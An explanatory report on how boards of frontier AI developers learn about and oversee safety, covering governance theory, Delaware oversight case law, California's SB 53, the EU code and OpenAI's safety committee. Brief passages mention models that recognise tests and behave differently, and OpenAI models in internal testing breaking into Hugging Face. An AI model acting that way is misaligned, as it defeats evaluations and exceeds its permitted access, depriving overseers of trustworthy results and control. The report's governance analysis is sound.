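# How company boards oversee safety at frontier AI developers, and what directors know firsthand

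## What a board does and how directors learn about safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board of directors is legally responsible for supervising its managers, and that supervision includes safety. Managers decide what to train, how to test it for dangerous abilities and when to release it. Directors check those decisions and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but most of what they know about the decisions comes from the managers who made them.

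*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) names three technical areas into which experts commonly sort catastrophic risks from AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and harmful behaviour by models that act autonomously. To manage these risks, developers run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. For a director, overseeing safety largely means checking whether managers follow that framework and whether it is adequate.

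### Directors, committees and observers

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists a board's main functions in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. The board guides strategy, oversees major spending, reviews how the company handles risk, and selects, monitors and if necessary replaces the chief executive. Managers run the company day to day. Some countries separate supervision from management by having a supervisory board and a management board. Others use a single board that includes both executives and outsiders, so a chief executive may belong to the board that supervises them.

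For that reason, the kind of director matters. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) wrote its definitions for banks, but they work for other companies too. An executive director also has management responsibilities, and a non-executive director has none. An independent director is a non-executive director whose judgement is free of undue influence, which in practice means they do not work for the company and have no major financial tie to it beyond their board seat.

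Boards hand detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject in more depth. The average American public-company board has about ten members, and its audit committee has four (Sikora, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, 2025). Under the OECD principles, the whole board normally stays responsible for the decisions, so the other six or so directors answer for matters they know mostly through their colleagues. At OpenAI, for example, company leaders brief a safety committee of directors on evaluations, and the committee can help delay a release (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Anthropic has a separate trust that elects a majority of its board.

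A board observer may attend meetings and see board papers but has no vote. Gasaway and Winter (2025) explain in *The Board Observer* that observers also owe the company no fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on its behalf. Observers' access depends entirely on a contract, which often excludes legal advice and trade secrets. Delaware law generally gives directors of companies incorporated there unrestricted access to company information. An observer at an AI developer could therefore hear the board discuss a new model but have no right to see its test results.

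Most directors have little time to use the access they have. In a 2024 survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, private-company directors reported spending an average of 148 hours a year on board work, and public-company directors 242. Sikora puts the figure for independent directors at more than 300 hours, up from under 250 a decade earlier. Even 300 hours is only about six hours a week, which must also cover the accounts, executive pay and acquisitions. Models also change too quickly for that schedule. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, while a rapid audit review takes six to eight weeks. A review that a board orders on the day of one release may finish about halfway to the next.

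### The life of a frontier model

A model goes through training, evaluation, internal use, release and monitoring after release, but the stages overlap and developers often go back a step. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, therefore treats risk assessment as continuous. Developers who sign it commit to light tests at chosen trigger points during development, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards.

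Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using very large amounts of data. Research leaders and the chief executive usually decide whether to start a training run of a given size and whether to continue it. The board is more likely to see this decision as a budget item, since it is responsible for major capital spending, and directors can approve the money without hearing much about what the run may produce. They would need to know which dangerous abilities the developers expect and what result would make the developers pause. Some of this should already be on paper, since signatories of the European code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

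At the evaluation stage, developers decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and whether the results cross a threshold in the safety framework. Safety teams run the tests, and senior managers typically approve the conclusion. A director who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not work hard enough to draw it out. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of an international scientific review. It is therefore useful for directors to know how the testers got the score, including how much time and skill they spent and whether they looked for signs that the model had recognised the test.

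Internal use begins when a developer lets its own staff or automated systems work with a model that the public does not have. This stage is the hardest to describe because outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they release products. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some researchers suspect that internal governance for it may be largely absent. If so, the decision could fall to whichever engineering manager turns on access. Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the possible harms, and add that outside checks mostly do not cover this period. Customers and journalists are also unlikely to raise the matter with directors. A director would therefore want to know which company systems the model can reach, with what permissions, and whether anyone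 was watching from the first day.

The decision that boards most obviously have a claim on is whether to release a model, in what form and under what conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the published frameworks of 12 developers. Only three score above 10% for board-level oversight of risk, and one of those three has no designated risk committee. In most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These findings come from documents, and a board may do more or less than its company has written down. Judging a release is also harder than judging one safeguard, because developers now layer protections across training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does limited damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. A director needs to know which of those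 layers someone has seriously tried to break, and how well those attempts worked.

Gomez and colleagues suggest checks for auditors that a director could equally well ask about. A director could ask whether any release went ahead despite written, unresolved safety concerns, whether customers use the same version that the safety team tested, and whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a decision. Engineers can verify cryptographically that the versions match. Asking these questions takes little technical knowledge, and the answers are hard to fudge if the records exist.

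After release, staff in security and operations watch for misuse and failures. They decide what counts as an incident and who hears about it, but senior managers would normally decide whether to withdraw or restrict a model. A director needs to see the incidents themselves, with dates, and the near misses, because a count of incidents depends on what somebody chose to log. Even a diligent company can lose the evidence. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical but plausible audit finding in which routine deletion rules had purged the relevant conversations before investigators reached them.

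### Four routes to a director

Directors learn about safety by four routes. The main one is management's reports and briefings, where a report means any account that others prepare for directors, from a slide deck to a dashboard. Everyone who handles a report can filter it. A researcher writes up a test, a team leader shortens the write-up, a lawyer adjusts the wording, and the chief executive's office decides whether it makes the agenda. A doubt can disappear along the way even if everyone acts in good faith. The OECD states that non-executive directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers. Still, a director with six hours a week for the job needs this route, because no other covers the whole company in an orderly way.

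Staff can also speak to directors directly, either by arrangement, as when a safety researcher presents to a committee, or through a confidential channel for complaints. The OECD recommends that the audit committee, an ethics committee or a similar body offer employees such a channel, and that non-executives have access to people like the internal auditor and the head of risk. Managers can limit what directors hear by choosing who presents and by staying in the room. Employees hold back too, because they have careers and often shares to protect. A worried employee may be wrong or know only part of the problem.

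The third way directors learn about safety is from evaluators and auditors outside the management chain. Some work outside the company, such as a research group that tests a model before release, and the company controls their contracts and access. Internal auditors are employees, but their unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), such a unit could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers somewhere to go, although senior management can capture it.

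What auditors can conclude depends on how much access they get. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types: structural (organisation charts, policies, board minutes), procedural (how staff should carry out the policies), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (test results, system logs, the model itself). With only structural and procedural evidence, an auditor can establish that a sensible control exists on paper. They need operational evidence to find out whether people follow it, and technical evidence, which is also the most dangerous to leak, to check the model's behaviour. Who receives the findings also matters, because if an evaluator reports to managers who then summarise the result for the board, directors are still relying on management's account.

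Finally, directors can visit and look for themselves. The host may filter what they see by picking the date, the room and the people, or even by staging the visit. Directors also miss things they don't know how to recognize.

### Expertise and access

A director's "firsthand knowledge" of AI can refer to expertise, the ability to understand what one is shown, or to access, the chance to see it at all. A machine-learning professor who reads only the same slides as the other directors has expertise without access, while a former banker with a login to the test database has access without expertise. For oversight, direct knowledge means what a director has seen, tried or heard from the people doing the work, without a management summary in between. It depends on access, and expertise determines how much a director learns from it.

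Expertise is scarce on boards generally. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, cites surveys in which two-thirds of directors say their boards do not know enough about AI and only 23% describe themselves as fluent in it. The surveys cover companies at large, and directors of AI developers may well know more. But the skills on a board change slowly. Sikora reports that the share of directors who list technology skills in their biographies has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years.

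Directors can gain access in an afternoon if someone grants it. Boards can also hire expertise, and the OECD recommends that non-executives be able to take independent advice at the company's expense. But an adviser who sees only the board papers will miss whatever the papers leave out. Access also helps directors with no training in machine learning, who can still notice that a test finished two days after the launch announcement, or that the person who ran it looks unhappy with the summary.

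### What a visit means at an AI company

A director of a mining company can go down the mine, but a director of a frontier AI developer would learn almost nothing by walking past people at laptops. Firsthand visits, meaning time spent where the work happens, have to take other forms at an AI developer.

The simplest way for directors to learn about a model firsthand is to use it before release. A director who types their own requests, rather than those from a prepared demonstration, gets a sense of what the model can do that a test score does not convey. These requests are a small sample, though, and few directors could tell whether an answer about a virus would help someone make one. They would also need to know whether the version they used had its safeguards switched on.

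Directors can learn more by reading raw test results. Records of red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model's safeguards, contain the attacks and the model's replies, while a board paper might contain one line reporting that the safeguards held. Some of this material could help an attacker, so companies have legitimate reasons to restrict it. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms where auditors can examine files on an isolated machine but cannot copy or export anything. Directors could read test results under the same conditions.

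A director who sits in on a release decision can see who objects, how long the discussion lasts, and whether anyone mentions a competitor's launch date. But people may talk differently with a director present, and a director who joins in the decision is badly placed to judge it afterwards. Sikora makes the related point that directors cannot keep adding hours to the role without raising questions about their independence.

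Talking to researchers one-on-one takes little effort and is probably the best way for directors to find a doubt that the papers left out. How well it works depends largely on who chooses the researchers and whether the researchers believe the conversation will stay private.

Whether directors learn more from seeing the work firsthand than from reading reports is an empirical question, and so is how often hosts arrange what visitors see. The evidence on both is scattered. Economic theory and corporate law help explain why directors end up under-informed and what information they may demand. Developers' documents set out what directors should receive, and testimony and incident records show, in a few cases, what they did receive. Other industries have a longer record. It includes accident inquiries that reconstructed what boards knew beforehand, as well as statistical studies and trials of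 boards and of visits by leaders, such as the scheduled ward visits that hospitals call walkrounds. The most recent material concerns embedded evaluators, who are outside safety researchers working inside an AI company for weeks or longer with access to its internal systems. They are not directors, but their work is the closest evidence of what a director with similar time and access might find.

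## Theory and law on what directors can and must find out

Managers work at the company all week and choose what to measure, so they will always know more than directors. How much directors learn depends partly on whether the chief executive wants them to be informed, and partly on how much the law requires them to find out for themselves.

### Why a strict board may hear less

Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they need information for both jobs. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that a chief executive who explains the company's options frankly gets better advice but also gives directors what they need to overrule the chief executive. Frankness is riskier for the chief executive when the board is tougher. Past some point, tougher monitoring leaves the board less informed, and shareholders might do better with a friendlier board.

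Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the mathematics in an earlier working paper of the same title. In their model, a company must choose one of many projects. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth looking at, and directors have time to study only one group. If the chief executive points them to the right group, they can work out which project in it is best. Otherwise they may have nothing useful to say. Directors then decide how hard to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they choose the project. If it fails, the chief executive chooses after hearing their advice. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also enjoys making the decision.

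The choice to share information comes down to one comparison. Let V0 be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and V1 the smaller uncertainty that remains with it. Let b be the value they place on staying in control, and I the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it easier to oppose the chief executive. The chief executive shares what they know if:

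V0 − V1 ≥ I × V1 × (b − V1)

The left side is the chief executive's gain from better advice. On the right, I × V1 is the extra chance that directors, once informed, will take the decision away from the chief executive. The bracket is the chief executive's loss if that happens, which is the value of control minus the benefit of having well-informed directors make the choice.

In the model, V0 is always 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose the chief executive's preferred project and the shareholders' are 0.05 apart, on a scale where the best project lies between 0 and 1. V1 is then about 0.016. A chief executive who values control at 5 will share information with any board whose independence is below roughly 0.85. For one who values control at 10, the cut-off is about 0.42. These inputs are invented, but they show how a powerful chief executive who values control might share information with a moderately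 independent board and withhold it from a very independent one.

The result depends on the chief executive wanting advice. If directors can offer nothing useful, V0 and V1 are equal, and a chief executive who cares about control has no reason to share information with a board that has any independence. Directors of AI developers who know little about machine learning may have almost nothing useful to offer on technical questions. Wide disagreement has the same effect. In the model, once the projects preferred by the chief executive and the directors are at least 1/4 apart on that 0-to-1 scale, the chief executive assumes that directors are slanting their advice and learns nothing from it. A director who would delay a release for safety reasons and a chief executive who is racing a competitor might well be that far apart.

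Adams and Ferreira also assume that a chief executive can stay silent without penalty. They reason that directors, who spend little time at the company, may not know what information they need, and that punishing every silence would be unwise because the chief executive sometimes has nothing to tell them. This reasoning fits discussions of strategy, but it is much weaker for safety at an AI company. There, directors can name what they want in advance, such as the evaluation results for every model, the full incident list and any written objections to a release, and they will notice if it doesn't arrive. A chief executive could still send something thin or misleading, but the model does not cover that case because it assumes the chief executive can withhold information but cannot lie.

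### What changes when directors have their own sources

In the model, directors may also learn the crucial information without the chief executive's help. This doesn't affect the chief executive's decision to share, because silence achieves nothing if directors already know. But the more often directors find out for themselves, the less damage silence does. With the invented numbers from above, a fully independent board whose chief executive tells it nothing exerts, on average, about 22% of the monitoring effort of a fully informed board if directors find out for themselves 10% of the time, and about 91% if they do so 90% of the time. Adams and Ferreira conclude that making boards more independent is not enough to improve governance unless they also get better access to information. When access is good, shareholders have less reason to want a friendly board.

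For a frontier developer, the most useful implication of the theory is that appointing stricter directors without giving them another source of information could leave them worse informed than the people they replaced. But the model assumes that the chief executive cannot influence the directors' own sources. That assumption fails if the chief executive's office arranges their visits or the chief executive can end an evaluator's contract.

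Splitting the board's two jobs between different people does not solve the problem. Adams and Ferreira consider a company with one board that advises and another that only supervises. The advisers cannot overrule the chief executive, who therefore talks freely to them but tells the supervisors nothing if keeping control matters enough. The supervisors then know only what they find out themselves. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can resemble a supervisory board. A safety committee that exists only to check managers might too, but in practice its members usually also sit on the full board, so they hear some of what the chief executive tells directors when seeking advice. In the model, the two boards never share information.

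None of this is evidence that chief executives behave this way, and Adams and Ferreira say it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. Their model also concerns the value of the company, and a release that endangers the public may be good for shareholders for a long time.

### How much a clean visit should reassure directors

Suppose directors visit the company or read its test records and find nothing wrong. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely they were to spot a problem if there was one. The figures in this example are invented, but researchers have measured how advance notice affects real inspections.

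Say that the chance of a serious lapse, such as a safety team skipping a required test, is 20%. If there is a lapse, an announced visit reveals it 20% of the time and an unannounced visit 70% of the time. To keep things simple, visitors never report a lapse that isn't there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a lapse after a clean visit:

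P(lapse | clean visit) = P(clean visit | lapse) × P(lapse) ÷ P(clean visit)

If 20% of companies have a lapse and an announced visit misses 80% of lapses, 16% of companies will have a lapse and still get a clean visit (0.8 × 0.2). The 80% with no lapse will also get clean visits. The chance of a lapse after a clean announced visit is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.96, or about 17%, so directors who started at 20% have learned almost nothing. An unannounced visit misses only 30% of lapses, so a clean one lowers the chance to 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%.

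Under these assumptions, a visit that finds a lapse proves that there is one, whoever picked the date. Announced visits can therefore be worth making for the lapses they occasionally find, even though directors should take little comfort from the ones that go well. The chance of a lapse after a clean visit also depends on how likely one was beforehand. If directors had good reason to put the initial chance at 50%, a clean announced visit would lower it to 44% and a clean unannounced one to 23%.

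Directors usually have a report as well as a visit, but the two may not be independent checks. Suppose the initial chance of a lapse is 20%, and the report and the visit each reveal half of all lapses. If they are independent, the visit catches half of the lapses that the report left out, so a quarter escape both. The chance of a lapse after two clean results is then 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%.

Now suppose the same manager writes the report and plans the visit. The manager shows visitors the problems already in the report and steers them away from the rest, so the visit reveals 90% of the reported lapses and 10% of the unreported ones. Overall, it still reveals half of all lapses, as before. But a clean report alone lowers the chance of a lapse to 11%, and a clean visit after that lowers it only to about 10% (0.09 ÷ 0.89).

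The table gives the same results for 1,000 imaginary companies, 200 of which have a serious lapse.

| What directors have | Companies with a lapse that nobody noticed | Companies that look clean | Chance of a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Clean announced visit | 160 | 960 | 17% |
| Clean unannounced visit | 60 | 860 | 7% |
| Clean report | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| Clean report and clean independent visit | 50 | 850 | 6% |
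| Clean report and clean visit, both run by the same manager | 90 | 890 | 10% |

The manager in this example need not be dishonest. Someone who believes a problem is minor will leave it out of both the report and the tour.

### Delaware's oversight duty

Delaware has the most developed law on what directors must find out, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. Stockholders who believe directors ignored a danger can sue them on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Because the suit is over the company's losses, there may be nothing to recover if a model injures people and the company never pays for it. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no stockholders to bring such a suit. This is one reason attorneys general matter there and OpenAI has separate agreements with those of Delaware and California.

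In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. The Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware's corporate disputes, read that ruling much more narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). The court was reviewing a settlement involving Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Caremark had paid doctors who referred patients to it. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million in all.

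Caremark's directors had received quite a lot of information. An outside auditor reported in 1993 that it had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. Management told the board that it was training the sales force in the law on referral payments, and experts advised that the company's contracts were lawful but could be challenged. The directors probably did not know the details of the payments that led to the criminal charges. Allen thought a court was very unlikely to find that they had breached their duty, and he approved the settlement.

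The lasting part of Allen's opinion is that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. How much detail they receive is a matter for their business judgement. They need not know about every part of the business, which Allen thought impossible in a large company. They are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to ensure that a reasonable reporting system exists. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff hoping to win a judgment.

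Delaware's Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. According to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the bank's board had put considerable resources into compliance, approved the relevant policies, assigned named staff and departments to report suspicious transactions, and received periodic reports from them. The stockholders lost because this system existed, even though the reports had not prevented the failures.

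Under *Stone*, directors can breach their oversight duty by never setting up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The court treated both as bad faith, and so as disloyalty to the company. Delaware lets companies waive directors' liability for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and many companies have such waivers. An oversight claim can therefore survive a waiver, but stockholders have to show that directors knew they were neglecting the job, which is much harder than showing that they did it badly.

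### What the Blue Bell and Boeing boards received

In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria killed three people and forced the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries to recall all its products. A stockholder had obtained the company's board minutes, so Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, could compare what managers knew with what they told the board. The stockholder's lawsuit was at an early stage, when the court accepts a plaintiff's well-supported allegations as true.

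Managers had five positive listeria tests in 2013. In January 2014, an outside laboratory reported two presumptive positives from the Oklahoma plant within a week. The board met five days after the second, and the minutes contain no mention of listeria. There were ten positive tests during 2014. Directors heard at their April meeting about "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator, and in September that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on February 19, 2015, the same day swabs from the Texas plant tested positive, and again did not discuss listeria. Directors first discussed the problem on February 25, two days after the company began a limited recall, and then left the response to management.

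Everything the Blue Bell directors heard about sanitation in that period may have been true, but they heard about the good audit and not the bad tests. This is the clearest case in these rulings of information being filtered before it reached the board. It shows why a board that hears only what managers choose to raise cannot tell whether the company is safe.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine did not accept that any of this amounted to oversight by the board. The manuals and inspections were for managers, and managers at almost any company will mention operations at a board meeting. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to directors. Strine called food safety "mission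 critical" for a company with essentially one product, and the court let the suit go ahead.

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a far larger company. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The court let the stockholders' claims against the directors proceed. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the full board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees had no way of taking safety concerns to the board. They also alleged that management reported to the directors only occasionally, and that these reports tended to contain favourable news or matters of strategy.

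After the first crash, directors could tell that something might be wrong without hearing it from a manager. The judge found it reasonable to infer that they treated the crash mainly as a publicity and litigation problem, accepted management's assurances about the aircraft, and did not look into its safety themselves. The stockholders therefore had a claim both that the board lacked a proper system for safety information and that it disregarded a warning. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. According to the note, the board was also alleged to have wrongly focused on rapid production, which may be familiar to directors of AI developers.

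Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the *Boeing* ruling in a series of recent cases in which the court has found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. This is a real but limited change since Caremark. Boeing settled before trial, so no court ever established what its directors knew. The Blue Bell stockholder nearly failed at the first step, which has little to do with safety. Before suing on a company's behalf, stockholders normally have to show that a majority of the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. On the claim against Blue Bell's managers, the lower court counted seven such directors out of fifteen, one short of the eight needed. The Supreme Court counted an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

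### Why a poor reporting system can still protect directors

Courts in these cases ask whether directors made a good-faith effort to set up a system, not whether it worked. In *Marchand*, Strine lists the things that usually defeat such a suit: a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports to the board, or the use of outside monitors, auditors or consultants. General Motors' directors won an early dismissal although customers had died, because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board and the stockholders were in effect arguing that it should have been better. In another case Strine cites, managers had deliberately hidden wrongdoing from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

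If an AI developer's safety committee meets every quarter and reads a management summary, its directors would probably avoid liability under this standard, even if the summary leaves out the most worrying test result. They would risk liability mainly if they had stopped paying attention or had seen a clear warning and done nothing.

It also matters whether the danger involves breaking the law. Allen described liability for losses caused by failing to comply with legal standards, and the strongest cases since then involve companies under heavy safety regulation. By contrast, stockholders of the bank Citigroup failed with a claim over billions of dollars lost on subprime mortgages, a business risk that turned out badly. For years, training and releasing a dangerous AI model broke few specific laws. Bafus, Bell and Grasso write in *AI in the Boardroom* that the oversight duty covers AI where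 it is a mission-critical risk to the business. That description seems to fit frontier developers at least as well as any other company, but no court decision in this line of cases concerns one.

### Relying on reports

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions or reports from its officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The provision would normally protect a director of an AI developer who votes for a release because the head of safety has reported that the model passed its evaluations.

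Directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance" on what executives tell them, as Delaware's Supreme Court put it in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a twenty-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement. The court held that they could not rely on that presentation, because the chief executive did not know the terms well either. A release briefing from an executive who had not read the underlying test results might raise a similar question, though Delaware courts have been much more forgiving in most cases since.

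Directors also can't rely on a report once they learn it is wrong, which gives them an incentive not to look beyond the board papers. A director who reads only those papers can point to section 141(e). One who hears from researchers that a test was botched can no longer rely on a paper that says it went well, and must act on what they heard or risk looking like the directors who ignored a warning. A cautious lawyer might well prefer the first director's position. The risk of talking to researchers is easy to exaggerate, though, because directors can usually deal with it by asking questions, putting the concern on record and following it up.

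Delaware law does not stop directors from investigating firsthand. Under section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and can ask the Court of Chancery to order access if managers refuse. This right covers existing records, but it does not obviously entitle a director to use an unreleased model, sit in on a release meeting or interview a researcher in private. A board that wants such access would do better to write it into its own rules.

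Stockholders have a narrower right to records than directors do, and they used it to obtain the Blue Bell minutes. Since Delaware amended the section in 2025, they generally get formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, and much less often emails. Most of the evidence in a future case will therefore be records of what directors formally asked for and received. A director's private conversation with a worried engineer may not appear in that evidence unless the director has it recorded in the minutes.

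### Laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must update the person who made a report on its investigation every month, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

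Blue Bell had no such rule, and according to the complaint, Boeing's employees had no such channel to the board. Under SB 53, directors should be told what employees disclosed and how the company responded, and managers cannot lawfully withhold a disclosure because they consider it too minor. In terms of Adams and Ferreira's model, this gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive's willingness to share.

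However, the channel is only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something may not qualify. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who thinks a test was too easy might hesitate to claim that much. The company also runs the process. These companies release models so often that if an employee raises a concern just after one quarterly update, a company that does only the minimum could release the model before its directors hear about it.

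SB 53 may have a larger effect on directors through its safety framework requirement, which does not mention them. Large developers must publish a framework, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own safety rules. A board that never checks whether managers follow the framework would then be neglecting legal compliance at the centre of its business, which is much closer to the Blue Bell case than a bad commercial bet would be. The fines are trivial for companies of this size, so stockholders would probably have to sue over other losses, such as those from lawsuits or lost customers after an accident.

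Commitment 8 of the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale danger from the most capable models. Signatories agree to divide up four jobs: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Gomez and colleagues explain that the results of the assurance work must go to the board or an equivalent governance body, but companies may choose who does the work and how.

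The code also describes an arrangement that meets the commitment. Oversight goes to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit handles assurance, supported by an internal audit team or outside assessors. Management must ensure they all have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Directors of a company that followed this closely would get at least one account of safety from someone who does not build the models.

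Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code leaves much to the company's judgement, including which assessments are appropriate and whether to use outside assessors. It lets directors see the conclusions of the assurance work but does not require them to examine the supporting evidence.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, examine OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, which SB 53 does not do. A mandatory committee would give safety a regular place on the board's agenda, which it lacked at Blue Bell. It would also give directors one of the usual defenses against an oversight suit. Unless legislators also specified what information the committee must receive, and from whom, directors could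 gain protection from lawsuits without learning more about safety.

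## What AI developers' documents say their directors see

Delaware law lets directors ask for almost any company record, but the company's own rules determine what they receive without asking, and when. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of these rules to show how a safety finding gets from the staff who produce it to the directors. At both companies, it goes through managers first. OpenAI's directors are supposed to hear about it before a major release, while Anthropic's usually hear after executives have decided.

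### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after its board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) announced that the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman would lead it. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of safety systems, so six of the nine original members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman had a say in what it recommended about his own decisions.

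That membership let the outside directors question the people responsible for the safety tests without waiting for a briefing. But they had to do it in front of the chief executive, where a nervous employee is less likely to admit a doubt.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Altman and the employees left the committee. It now had a chair who could interpret test results himself and a member who knew a great deal about theft and hacking, but the testers were no longer members.

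Company leaders brief OpenAI's safety committee on major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on the results of monitoring after release. It also has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, and it approves the criteria a model must meet before launch. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI was then releasing.

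These reports cover release much better than other stages of a model's life. Reports on "future models" might include a model still in training, but the announcement does not give the committee a say in whether to start or continue a training run. It also does not mention internal use, although OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Managers also have room to decide which releases count as major, and possibly which employees represent the safety teams.

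### The agreements with two attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It also holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change because they supervise charities, but they agreed not to in return for written commitments, several of which concern the SSC.

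Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the for-profit. A contract between the two organizations must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. This lets directors act on concerns that the thresholds don't capture.

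The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. In both states' versions, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety issues, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell California before materially changing the committee's authority. This would make it harder for the company to weaken the committee quietly than if it had only announced the committee in a blog post.

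Kolter sits on the Foundation's board, not the for-profit's, but he may attend every meeting of the for-profit's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the for-profit's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. Most board observers have weaker rights.

The agreement still ties Kolter's access to what other directors see. If managers leave a bad test result out of the for-profit board's papers, his observer rights won't entitle him to see it. At Blue Bell, an observer with the same rights would have heard about the good sanitation audit but not the listeria.

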